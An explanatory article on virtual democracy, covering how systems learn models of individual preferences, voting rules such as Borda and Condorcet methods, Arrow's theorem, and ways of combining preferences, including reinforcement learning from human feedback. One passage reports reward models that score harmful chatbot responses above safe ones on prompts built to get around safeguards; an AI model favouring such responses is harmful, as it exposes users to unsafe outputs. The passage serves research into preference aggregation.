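# Combining learned models of many people's preferences to make a single decision

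## The problem and the voting concepts it uses

Virtual democracy is a method for automating decisions that people disagree about. A computer system learns a model of each person's preferences from their answers to sample cases. When a real case comes up, the system predicts how each person would rank the options and combines the predictions, usually with a voting rule. The method makes the predictions with machine learning and combines them using ideas from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision.

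The standard example is 412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh. It takes calls from shops, caterers and universities that have food about to expire, finds a non-profit organisation that can use it, and sends a volunteer to deliver it. When *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, 2017) described its work, the charity had 238 recipient organisations, including food pantries and homeless shelters, and one community manager and an intern made all the matches. Donations arrived at random times, occasionally several at once, and the staff had to find a recipient and a driver for each one quickly. The manager considered distance first and then need, but she admitted that she also favoured places that were easy to reach by phone. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) later reported that a dispatcher handled over 100 donations on a busy day, and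 that 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations.

The people involved disagree about what a better distribution would be. Lee, Kim and Lizarondo showed their interviewees three schemes: give the food to the nearest organisation, draw lots with equal chances, or draw lots with better chances for those in greater need. Of five volunteers, three thought equal chances fairest, one chose need and one distance. None of the donors preferred equal chances; they wanted short trips or the greatest impact for their food. Most recipient organisations favoured need at first, but three of them declined to rank the criteria for measuring it. The clients who eat the food all chose need, and one of them proposed that people vote on which factors should count.

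People can't vote on every donation, however, because they would have to compare hundreds of organisations, dozens of times a day, before the food spoiled. Direct democracy has long had a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* quotes Green-Armytage on what happens when citizens must vote on every issue: if they all study each one, they can do little else; if they vote without studying, the results are close to random or follow the simplest publicity; and if only a few vote, some groups have too little say. Voters can reduce this work by delegating to a representative, but the representative still has to be available whenever a donation comes in, whereas a model that has learned a person's preferences is always available.

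### From a suggestion to a four-step scheme

In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) considered how a machine should decide moral questions, such as which patient receives a kidney, when people weigh the relevant factors differently. The machine's designers could adopt the values of one person or group, or only the values that everybody shares. They could also combine what they had inferred about many people. The researchers suggested in passing that one way to do this was to model each person's moral values and have the models vote on the options. An earlier position paper by Greene and colleagues had proposed using tools from social choice theory for ethical decisions.

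Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the remark into a working procedure. In their scheme, as in the rest of the subject, a voter is anyone whose preferences the system models and counts, whether or not an election ever takes place. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Data collection.** Each voter compares pairs of options, a few dozen pairs in all. A list of features describes each option. For a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash, the features include the number of victims and their ages; for the food charity, they include the distance to the recipient and the date of its last donation.
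2. **Learning.** From these comparisons the system builds a preference model for each voter, a function that predicts how the voter would rank any set of options, including options that no one has seen before.
3. **Summarisation.** The system merges the individual models into a single summary model, which approximates the preferences of the whole population.
4. **Aggregation.** At runtime, the moment when the system faces a particular case, it deduces how the voters would rank the options at hand and applies a voting rule to those rankings.

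The car's software would reach the fourth step only if every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not resolve it.

Summarisation is optional. Noothigattu and colleagues needed it because they had answers from 1.3 million people and a car has only a fraction of a second to decide. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked on the food charity's problem, which involved few voters and allowed more time. They left the step out, avoiding a possible loss of accuracy, and had the system consult every individual model for each decision. They also named the approach virtual democracy, and called the models virtual voters because they stand in for real ones. Procaccia, a co-author of both papers, teaches the scheme in three steps, without summarisation, in the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* (2026).

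Writers apply the name "virtual democracy" somewhat loosely. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) includes work on kidney exchange, although Noothigattu and colleagues point out that no vote takes place in that work. Survey answers yield a weight for each type of patient, and the weights break ties between equally good sets of matches. *Generative Social Choice* also notes that in all its examples, the models only judge options that somebody has already listed. A more modest variant, used in *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), keeps the real vote and adds predicted ballots only for absent voters.

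### Rankings, profiles and voting rules

An option is one of the finitely many things the system can choose in a given case, here one of the organisations that could take the donation. A ranking orders all the options from best to worst. A profile collects the rankings of all the voters. If it does not matter who holds which ranking, the profile can give just the share of voters with each ranking, which is also the probability that a random voter has it. This form suits predictions because a preference model often gives a probability for each ranking instead of a single certain one. A voting rule is a procedure that turns any profile into a winner or a collective ranking.

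Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same profile. The *Voting Methods* entry gives an example with 21 voters and four options, which could represent four organisations competing for one donation.

| Voters | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C | D |
| 5 | A | C | B | D |
| 7 | B | D | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | D | A |

Plurality counts only first places. A has 8, B has 7, C has 6 and D has none, so A wins, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last.

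The Borda count gives an option one point for every other option that a voter ranks below it, and adds up the points over all voters. With four options, a first place is worth 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place 1. B has seven first places, nine second places and five third places, which makes 21 + 18 + 5 = 44 points. B wins, ahead of C with 38, A with 24 and D with 20.

Pairwise majority compares the options two at a time, and the one that more voters prefer wins each comparison. An option that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who debated voting methods with Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century. Here the Condorcet winner is C, which beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10, and D by 14 to 7, even though it has the fewest first places of the three contenders.

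The dispute between Condorcet's and Borda's approaches is still unresolved. Condorcet's counts how many of these head-to-head contests an option wins, while Borda's also counts the margins. B loses to C by one vote but beats D by 21 to 0, and under Borda's approach the win over D outweighs the loss to C.

Three further rules come up often in work on virtual democracy:

- Copeland's rule selects the option that beats the largest number of other options in pairwise contests.
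- Kemeny's rule selects the collective ranking with the fewest disagreements with the voters, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of options the other way round.
- Schulze's rule compares two options through chains of pairwise victories, rates each chain by its weakest victory, and places the option with the stronger chain to the other one higher.

All three rules are pairwise-majority consistent, a term Kahng and colleagues use for rules that follow the majority preference on every pair whenever those preferences form a ranking. In the example, C beats every other option, B beats D and A, and D beats A. These results form the ranking C, B, D, A, so all three rules put C first. By Kemeny's count, that ranking has 41 disagreements with the voters, close to the 47 for the Borda ranking B, C, A, D.

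Majority preferences do not always form a ranking. For every option the group could choose, there may be another that a majority prefers. This happens if one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no cleverer rule escapes every difficulty of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result in its present standard form. Take a finite group of people and more than two options, and consider any procedure that derives a collective preference from the people's rankings, in which ties may occur. No procedure meets all five of these conditions:

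- **Unrestricted Domain:** it accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Social Ordering:** its result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the result places x above y.
- **Non-Dictatorship:** there is no person whose strict preferences the result follows in every profile.
- **Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives:** the collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y.

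Every rule therefore violates at least one of the conditions. Pairwise majority violates Social Ordering, as the three-voter cycle shows. The Borda count violates Independence, as a small change to the 21-voter profile shows. If the seven voters in the third row move D below C, their ranking becomes B, C, D, A. No voter has changed the order of B and C, but C gains seven points and wins with 45 to B's 44.

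Arrow's framework fixes the people and the options, whereas the food charity faces a new list of options with each donation. This difference does not avoid Arrow's result, because if no procedure meets his conditions for even one fixed list, a procedure for many lists can hardly meet them.

Under the theorem, the designer must decide which condition to give up, and the choice depends on the use. Arrow himself accepted that Unrestricted Domain can be too strong. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own piece, for example, a rule need not handle a preference for a smaller piece. Similarly, a preference model of a known mathematical form may produce only certain profiles, and the rule then needs to work well only on those. Some predicted rankings will be wrong, so the rule must also tolerate prediction errors, a requirement that ordinary elections lack. Kahng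 and colleagues use this as their criterion and look for rules whose result is unlikely to change when the profile contains such errors. For the food charity, Lee and colleagues chose the Borda count because it is fairly simple and holds up well against them.

Technical reasons like these do not make the choice of rule neutral. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue that choosing an aggregation procedure is itself a moral decision, and that designers who leave a moral question to a vote have moved the question without answering it. The example of the 21 voters supports their argument in one respect, since whoever picks the rule also picks whether A, B or C gets the food.

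### Reproducing a vote and deciding well

We can ask of any system of this kind whether it reaches the decision that a real vote among the same people, under the same rule, would have reached, and whether that vote would have been a good way to decide. These questions are easy to confuse because a system that fails on either count may simply look like a bad system.

Kahng and colleagues aim to match the result of a real vote, which can be tested by holding one. The accuracy of the individual predictions is a poor substitute for that test. In the 21-voter profile there are six pairs of options, so the system makes 126 pairwise predictions. If its only error is to predict that one of the six voters in the last row prefers B to C, it is right more than 99% of the time, but pairwise majority elects B instead of C. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of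 Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, found the same gap in practice. They examined software that predicts missing votes in online public consultations, using four consultations with over 90,000 participants and a million votes. Models of comparable accuracy differed substantially in how well they preserved the overall pattern of support.

Reproducing the vote and making a good decision are separate aims, and they can conflict. People often judge the same dilemma differently when its wording changes. Conitzer and colleagues observe that a system would have to copy this inconsistency to mirror human judgement, but avoid it to judge coherently. They also hope that combining many views will give better moral decisions than any one person makes, because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". That seems plausible for mistakes peculiar to one person, but a prejudice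 that most voters share would remain in the result, and an accurate prediction of the vote would carry it into the decision.

Accurate predictions also don't answer the objection that some people should have had a vote but didn't. Lee and colleagues built models for the food charity's donors, volunteers, employees and recipient organisations, but not for the clients who eat the food. They left the clients out because the clients generally knew nothing about how the charity allocates donations, the charity had no contact details for them, and the staff of the recipient organisations could speak for their interests. But the clients interviewed in 2017 had all chosen need as the fairest basis for allocating donations, while the volunteers and donors were divided.

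## Learning a model of one person's preferences

To predict how a voter would rank options they have never seen, a system needs a rule that turns an option's features into its value for that voter. It must also allow for inconsistent answers from the voter. Random utility models, which date back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, do both, and most work on virtual democracy uses them.

### Random utility models

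A random utility model gives each option an average value to the person and adds random noise. The person prefers whichever option has the higher total. The noise stands for everything the model leaves out, such as moods, mistakes and features that nobody recorded. Sorting the options by their totals produces a ranking, so the model also gives a probability for every possible ranking of the options.

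The two standard versions differ in the shape of the noise. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, the noise follows a normal distribution with the same variance for every option. In the Plackett-Luce model, it follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The Plackett-Luce model has a simple formula for the probability of a whole ranking. The person picks each option first with probability proportional to the exponential of that option's scaled average value, then picks a second from the remaining options in the same way, and so on. The Thurstone-Mosteller model has no such formula, and the probability of even a single ranking can be hard to compute.

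The model must work for any list of options. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore require consistency, meaning that removing an option from a list must not change the probability of any ordering of the remaining options. They adapt a known result to show that any consistent model is equivalent to one in which the person sorts options by random utilities, so assuming random utilities is less restrictive than it looks. The stronger assumptions are about the shape of the noise and how an option's value depends on its features.

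The usual assumption is that value is linear in the features. If x is the list of an option's features and β is the person's list of weights, the average value is β·x, which means each feature times its weight, summed. Noothigattu and colleagues use Gaussian noise with variance ½ for each option. The difference between the totals of two options x and z then has mean β·(x − z) and variance ½ + ½ = 1. The person prefers x when this difference is positive, which happens with probability

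P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·(x − z)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With Gumbel noise, the same steps lead to a logistic curve in place of Φ, and the model for pairs is then called the Bradley-Terry model.

Suppose a volunteer for the food charity subtracts 0.2 from an organisation's average value for each kilometre of distance and adds 0.3 for each week since it last received food. An organisation 10 km away that has waited six weeks has an average value of −0.2, and one 4 km away that has waited one week has −0.5. The difference is 0.3, so the volunteer prefers the more distant organisation with probability Φ(0.3), or about 62%. Doubling both weights would raise this to about 73%, making the volunteer's answers more consistent. The volunteer's priorities would stay the same because they depend only on the ratio between the weights.

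Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the person's actual answers as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. If the person chose X₁ over Z₁, X₂ over Z₂ and so on, the probability of all the answers together is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is a sum:

L(β) = log Φ(β·(X₁ − Z₁)) + … + log Φ(β·(Xₙ − Zₙ)).

This function is easy to maximise because it is concave. The curve log Φ(t) is concave because it rises ever more slowly as t increases. Each term applies this curve to a quantity that is linear in β, which preserves concavity, and a sum of concave functions is concave. A concave function has no peak lower than its highest value, so a program that keeps moving uphill approaches that value wherever it starts. This made it practical for Noothigattu and colleagues to fit a separate model for each of more than a million people.

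### How many answers a model needs

To see how much data the method needs, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew. Each voter compared random pairs of options, with the noise the model assumes, and the researchers fitted weights to the answers. They then took 100 new lists of options and checked how often the Borda winner under the fitted weights matched the winner under the true weights.

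| Simulated set-up | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 options | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| 40 voters instead of 20 | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| 3 options instead of 5 | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 features instead of 10 | 74.6% | 88.2% |

Doubling the number of features hurt the results most, since each feature adds a weight that has to be estimated from the same answers. Adding voters helped even though nobody answered more questions, presumably because errors in different voters' models partly cancelled. The figures therefore describe the group's decision more than how well each model fits its voter. They are also a best case, because the simulated voters followed exactly the kind of model that the researchers fitted. Real people can still be fairly predictable if they answer enough questions. Many of the food charity's voters compared as many as 100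 pairs, and their models predicted comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy.

The largest application had far fewer answers per person. Noothigattu and colleagues used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each, from the Moral Machine website. In each comparison, a visitor to the site decides which of two groups a self-driving car should spare after its brakes fail. A session has 13 of these dilemmas, and the groups are made up of 20 types of character, including a pregnant woman, a male executive, a female doctor and a dog. According to *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the full dataset contains roughly forty million decisions from users in over two hundred countries.

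They described each option by 23 features: the number of characters of each type, whether the group was in the car or on the road, whether it was crossing legally, and the total number of characters. They had to estimate 23 weights for each person, one per feature, from 14 answers.

With fewer answers than features, maximum likelihood generally has no finite solution. Each answer supplies one difference, X − Z. If these differences are linearly independent, as they usually are in this case, some weights β make β·(X − Z) equal to 1 for every answer. The model then gives each actual answer a probability of Φ(1), or 84%. Tripling the weights raises this to Φ(3), or 99.9%, and larger weights keep raising it towards 100%, so no finite weights maximize the likelihood. This can happen even though the log-likelihood is concave, because a concave function can keep increasing without reaching a maximum.

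The total number of characters causes a further problem because it is the sum of 20 other features. Adding any number to its weight and subtracting the same number from the weight of each character type leaves every prediction unchanged, so no amount of data can show which of these sets of weights is right.

The usual remedy is regularisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the likelihood so that the best weights are finite and unique. But Noothigattu and colleagues specify plain maximum likelihood for fitting and mention no penalty. When the likelihood has no maximum, an optimiser still returns weights when it stops, but their size depends on the stopping rule as well as on the person. This matters if a system later averages the weights, because people with larger weights have more influence on the average.

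The tests on the Moral Machine data could not show how serious the problem was. Nobody knows what 1.3 million people would have chosen together, so the tests compared the summary model only with the fitted individual models. The paper acknowledges that 14 comparisons per person may be too few for accurate models, and points to a method that supplements each person's answers with other people's.

### Learning from other people's answers

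That method comes from *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018). It uses a hierarchical model that assumes each person's weights are a random draw from a normal distribution for their group, such as a country. The distribution's mean represents the group's shared values, and its covariance matrix describes how much people differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. The program estimates the group's distribution and each person's weights at the same time.

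The group distribution acts as a penalty that pulls a person's weights towards the group's average. This improves on an ordinary penalty, which pulls them towards zero, as if the person cared about nothing. The fewer answers a person has given, the stronger the pull. The covariances also help, because if people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, an answer about infants is evidence about both. Kim and colleagues also reduced the number of weights by describing the characters through 18 broader features such as "old", "female" and "non-human".

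Kim and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on data from 10,000 Moral Machine users. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and used it to predict the other five. Its accuracy rose steadily as the sample grew, although the number of answers per person stayed the same. A version that treated each person separately did not improve, because it could not use one person's answers to predict another's. The hierarchical model was also more accurate than versions that gave everyone the same weights. Kim and colleagues plot these accuracies as curves and give no figure for the gain, so its size is less certain than its direction.

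Pooling introduces errors for people with unusual views. After eight answers, the model of such a person is still close to the group's average, so its errors will lean toward the majority's preferences. Asking the person more questions reduces these errors.

When people do answer many questions, individual models can beat a pooled one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, over at least three sessions of 60 questions each. Neural networks trained on one person's answers predicted that person's choices better than GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on half of everyone's answers combined. The comparison is slightly unfair to pooling because the GPT-2 model, unlike a hierarchical model, could not adapt to each person.

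### When value is not linear in the features

Even with plenty of data, a linear model can only represent people who weigh features in a fixed proportion, and many people don't. In an interview study about kidney allocation, half of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites that study and examines how much harm the linear assumption can do. It considers evaluators who rate something on several criteria and then give an overall score, and assumes only that a better rating on one criterion never lowers the overall score.

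Kitch and Shah prove that for some preferences of this kind, the best linear model is as inaccurate as random guessing, up to a constant factor. Adding curves for single criteria or interactions between them does not remove the problem. A linear model can also reverse the relative importance of two criteria. These are worst cases, and linear models may fit real preferences better. Kitch and Shah therefore propose a method that fits any non-decreasing function but penalises its distance from a linear one, with the data determining the size of the penalty. On Tripadvisor hotel ratings, the method's reducible error (the part a better model could remove) was up to 69% lower than that of linear regression. But most of the total error was noise, so predictions improved only modestly.

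Their method learns a single function for a whole community of evaluators, but it would also work for one person who gave enough answers. Moral dilemmas are harder to model than hotels because everyone prefers a cleaner room, but people may disagree on whether a patient's age or past drinking should count at all. The designer would therefore have to determine the direction of each effect separately for each person.

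Some options have no list of features, such as proposals that people write in their own words. A computer can turn these texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers chosen so that similar texts lie close together. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows that ordinary embeddings capture the wrong kind of similarity for modeling preferences. It gives the example of a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard embedding model placed this statement closer to one that changed a few words to say the opposite than to one that made the same point in different words.

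To measure the problem, Blair and colleagues built 875 such triplets from statements by real participants. The best of four standard models picked the statement that agreed with the original in 48.3% of triplets, about the same as chance, and the other three did so in 6% to 27%. On ordinary data from online deliberations, the same models scored 58% to 65%, because people who agree often use similar words.

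The researchers then trained the best model on artificial triplets of the same kind, which made it give less weight to wording and raised its score on the difficult triplets to 80.0%. They also tested it on 11 sets of real deliberation data, where the task was to tell which of two statements a participant had rated higher, given only something the participant had written. Training raised the score on this task from 65.2% to 68.6%. Blair and colleagues got better results by using some participants' votes on each topic to learn a linear map from the original embedding to 20 dimensions, and predicting that people prefer statements close to their own in the new space. This method scored 77.6% on participants whose votes weren't used to fit the map, and it needed only about 50 labelled triplets to outperform the retrained model.

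The result is another random utility model, with Bradley-Terry noise and distance in place of a weighted sum. As in the hierarchical model, most of the information comes from other people's votes. A new participant has to provide only one text, which is far less work than making 100 comparisons, but the system still predicts more than a fifth of the pairs incorrectly. Blair and colleagues advise against basing binding decisions on such embeddings.

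Lequeu and colleagues describe how the consultation platform Remesh already combines the two kinds of information. It predicts missing votes from language-model representations of the proposals and hidden factors learned from the votes, much as a film service predicts ratings. Polis, another platform, replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that proposal before it groups the participants, so it does not tailor its predictions to each participant at that stage.

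A language model can also predict a person's next answer directly if its prompt contains their past answers. Nobody then has to choose features or fit weights, and the person can add explanations in their own words. But a language model that judges one pair at a time may make inconsistent predictions, such as that a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A system that relies on prompts therefore needs an extra step to turn its predictions into a ranking. In a random utility model, every set of totals forms a ranking, and if the noise is independent and identically distributed, the most probable answers to the three questions never form a cycle.

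### Whether there is a stable preference to learn

All these methods assume that a person's answers today are evidence of what they would say later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by repeating questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order.

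The larger of the two studies had 52 participants. On three of the repeated questions, almost everyone agreed, and people departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time. On the three controversial questions, they did so 12% to 14% of the time. Only five participants never changed an answer. A model that always predicted a person's usual answer would therefore get about one in eight answers to the controversial questions wrong.

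People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. The number of features on which the patients differed also explained little. The best predictor of a change was how close the two patients were in value under the person's own fitted weights. Kim and colleagues had found a related pattern in the Moral Machine data, where people took longest over the dilemmas for which their model's predictions were least certain.

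This much fits a random utility model, which predicts that people will waver when two options have nearly equal value. A change in the weights themselves would be more serious. To check for this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs of patients. Two logistic models of the same person agreed on 82.7% of pairs on average. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since even models of a simulated person who followed a fixed rule agreed on only 89.3%. The remaining gap of about seven points suggests some real inconsistency. Models of two different people agreed almost as often, on 77.7% of pairs, although these models used all of each person's sessions and so contained less noise.

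Keswani and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight features per patient. On average, their 404 participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers to a repeated question, depending on how many trade-offs it involved. Agreement between models from different sessions declined with the time between sessions, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Participants differed widely. The researchers called them stable or unstable according to whether they were above or below the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the agreement between their session models. On both measures, 147 people were stable and 153 were unstable. For those unstable on both, the individual neural networks' error rate was 11 to 16 percentage points higher than for the other groups, and it tended to grow as the training data aged.

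How a designer should handle changing answers depends on why they change, which choices alone do not reveal. Many of the more stable participants relied increasingly on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, which would make their early answers better evidence, or working out what they thought, which would favor the later ones. A designer can handle random lapses with a method that tolerates noise, but needs new data when people change their minds after reflection. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should also ask people for their reasons. Their study followed laypeople for a few weeks at most, so it does not show how far preferences drift over the years that a deployed system might run.

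Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel when a system combines many voters' preferences. But a general shift in opinion after the system collected its data would not cancel, and neither would a shared prejudice.

### Conflict within a person

The form of the question may also make a person's answers unstable. A pairwise comparison normally forces the person to choose, even when they can't decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) argues that people often judge by several priorities at once, with no settled way of trading them off. For example, someone may want a runaway trolley to spare as many people as possible and also to spare their family. If they are asked to choose between their mother and 1,000 strangers, they have strong reasons on both sides.

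Flanigan and Si's model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately, giving s⁺ for the first and s⁻ for the second. If both sums are small, the person is indifferent, as when a trolley must hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and nearly equal, the person is in conflict. A standard random utility model uses only the difference s⁺ − s⁻, which is close to zero in both cases, so it predicts a roughly even chance of either choice whether the person is indifferent or in conflict.

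Some evidence suggests that conflict of this kind is common. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from the kidney interviews, in which each of the 20 participants talked through three comparisons. They looked for signs of indecision, such as hedging, going back and forth, or saying that the choice was hard. Eighteen participants showed at least one sign, and eight showed signs in two or more comparisons. One person said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." These criteria are broad, and hedging while thinking aloud does not prove that a person has no preference.

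The simplest response is to let people say they are undecided. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, this considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn a person's weights. An undecided answer is informative because it shows that the evidence for the two sides is nearly balanced, or weak on both, whereas a forced choice shows only which side came out ahead. When the simulated people instead resolved their indecision at random or by a fixed bias, accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others. The simulated people were undecided in the way the learner's model assumed, so the reduction in questions may be smaller with real respondents.

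Another of their results is harder to work around. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of single-case comparisons can reveal how much weight a person gives to a priority about the whole pattern of decisions. Suppose that a system will make two donations, each to one of two recipients, and that a person mainly wants the recipients to get equal amounts but slightly favours a relative. To keep the amounts equal, the first donation should go to the relative if the other recipient will get the second, and to the other recipient if the relative will get the second. If a question about the first donation leaves the second open, these two considerations cancel, and the person's answers show only the slight preference for the relative. A standard learner then gives both donations to the relative, which is close to the worst outcome by the person's own priorities.

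The food charity's questions avoid part of this difficulty because they include some of the history, namely the date of each recipient's last donation. A preference about the overall distribution, such as wanting no fifth of the organisations to get most of the food, would still be hard to infer from the answers. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities directly and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons, but they have so far only outlined this approach.

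They also cover only one person at a time. A voting rule needs a ranking from every voter, so a system that records indecision must still treat a voter torn between two options as either ranking them equally or abstaining on that pair.

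## Three points at which preferences can be combined

A system that has collected answers from many people must at some stage turn them into one decision. It can do this at three points:

- Before it fits any model. The system pools everyone's answers and fits one model to all of them, as if a single person had given them.
- After it has fitted a model for each person. The system averages the models' parameters and decides with the resulting summary model.
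- At runtime. The system keeps the models separate, predicts how each person would rank the options at hand, and applies a voting rule to the predictions.

These designs can reach different decisions even if every model is accurate. Suppose a donation could go to either of two organisations, x and y. For 60% of the voters, the difference in average value β·(x − y) is 1, so each prefers x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. For the other 40%, the difference is −2, so each prefers x with probability Φ(−2), or about 2%.

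| Design | Calculation | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the answers | 0.6Φ(1) + 0.4Φ(−2) ≈ 0.514, so 51.4% of answers favour x | x, narrowly |
| Average the parameters | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2 | y |
| Let the predictions vote | 60% of voters probably prefer x, 40% y | x, by 60 to 40 |

The vote counts only which side each person is on, while the average also counts how far each person is from the midpoint. Pooling falls between the two, depending on the noise. With little noise, people nearly always choose the option they value more, so the pooled answers resemble a vote. With a lot of noise, every voter is near the middle of the curve Φ, where it is almost straight, so the pooled answers follow the average. In the example, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 1.2 lowers the share for x to 49.8%, and y wins. The standard logistic curve, which corresponds to still more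 noise, gives 48.6%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a three-option example in which doubling the noise scale reverses the pooled order of two options, although nobody's values have changed.

### Pooling and the Borda count

With more than two options, a pooled model has to turn many pairwise results into a ranking. If it is a Bradley-Terry model that can give each option any value, it ranks the options by their Borda scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof and traces the proof's main equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

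Let P(a, b) be the share of answers that prefer a to b, and suppose that the questions cover every pair equally often. The Borda score of a is the average of P(a, b) over all options b, with a's comparison to itself counted as ½. This is the ordinary Borda count on a different scale. The model gives each option a value r, and the fit minimises a loss to which each pair contributes

−P(a, b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(b, a) log σ(r(b) − r(a)),

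where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the logistic curve. A small increase in r(a) changes this contribution at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b). At the best fit, these rates must sum to zero over all b, because otherwise a change in r(a) would lower the loss. Therefore

average over b of P(a, b) = average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The left side is the Borda score of a. The right side is a function of r(a) that is the same for every option, and it increases with r(a) because σ does. So one option has a higher fitted value than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

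The proof requires enough answers to make the shares exact, and a best fit with finite values. A small penalty on large values guarantees that such a fit exists. The proof requires no assumptions about how people answer. In the profile of 21 voters, for example, the pooled model would rank B first with 44 of 63 possible points, although a majority prefers C to every other option.

Developers of language models use this kind of pooling on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restates the theorem for this setting and concludes that the standard method implicitly combines people's preferences by Borda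 count. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

A routine step in preparing the data can change the voting rule. Some developers replace the answers to each question with the majority's choice before fitting, because they consider the minority's answers noise. Every P(a, b) is then 0 or 1, and an option's score depends on how many head-to-head contests it wins. As Halpern and colleagues point out, this is Copeland's rule, which would rank C first for the 21 voters.

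Pooling answers that follow conflicting standards can produce a model that compromises between them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by how helpful the responses were and the other half by how harmless they were. Neither group was asked to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, the model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response above the safe one in 3.7% of cases, and the model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so in 52.4%. The model trained on both sets did so in 25.1%.

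The researchers also trained reward models that estimate a range of values for each response instead of a single one. In one version, the features of the responses explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. Such a drop can alert a developer to a conflict that an ordinary pooled model does not reveal. Another version rated the harmful response higher in 32.1% of cases when responses were scored by their average value, and in 13.4% when they were scored by the low end of their range.

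The Borda theorem no longer applies when the model must calculate an option's value from its features, as it must to judge options that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others that a linear model fitted to pooled comparisons can rank b above a even if everyone prefers a. One set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may misrank a pair that everyone agrees on. Averaging the parameters of individual linear models avoids this failure, because if β·(a − b) is positive for each voter's parameters β, it is also positive for the average of those parameters. A runtime vote avoids it too if the voting rule satisfies Arrow's Weak Pareto condition, as the Borda count does.

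The values in a pooled model are also easy to misread. The kidney-exchange study by Freedman and others pooled the answers of 289 people to set its tie-breaking weights. The chance that a random person prefers one type of patient to another is proportional to the first type's weight. Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights do not measure benefit. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the weights are 9 to 1, but treating the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much to society.

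### What averaging preserves

Noothigattu and colleagues wanted a summary model whose predicted profile for any list of options would match the average of the voters' profiles. Because the Thurstone-Mosteller model gives no simple formula for such a profile, they matched the voters' average utility instead.

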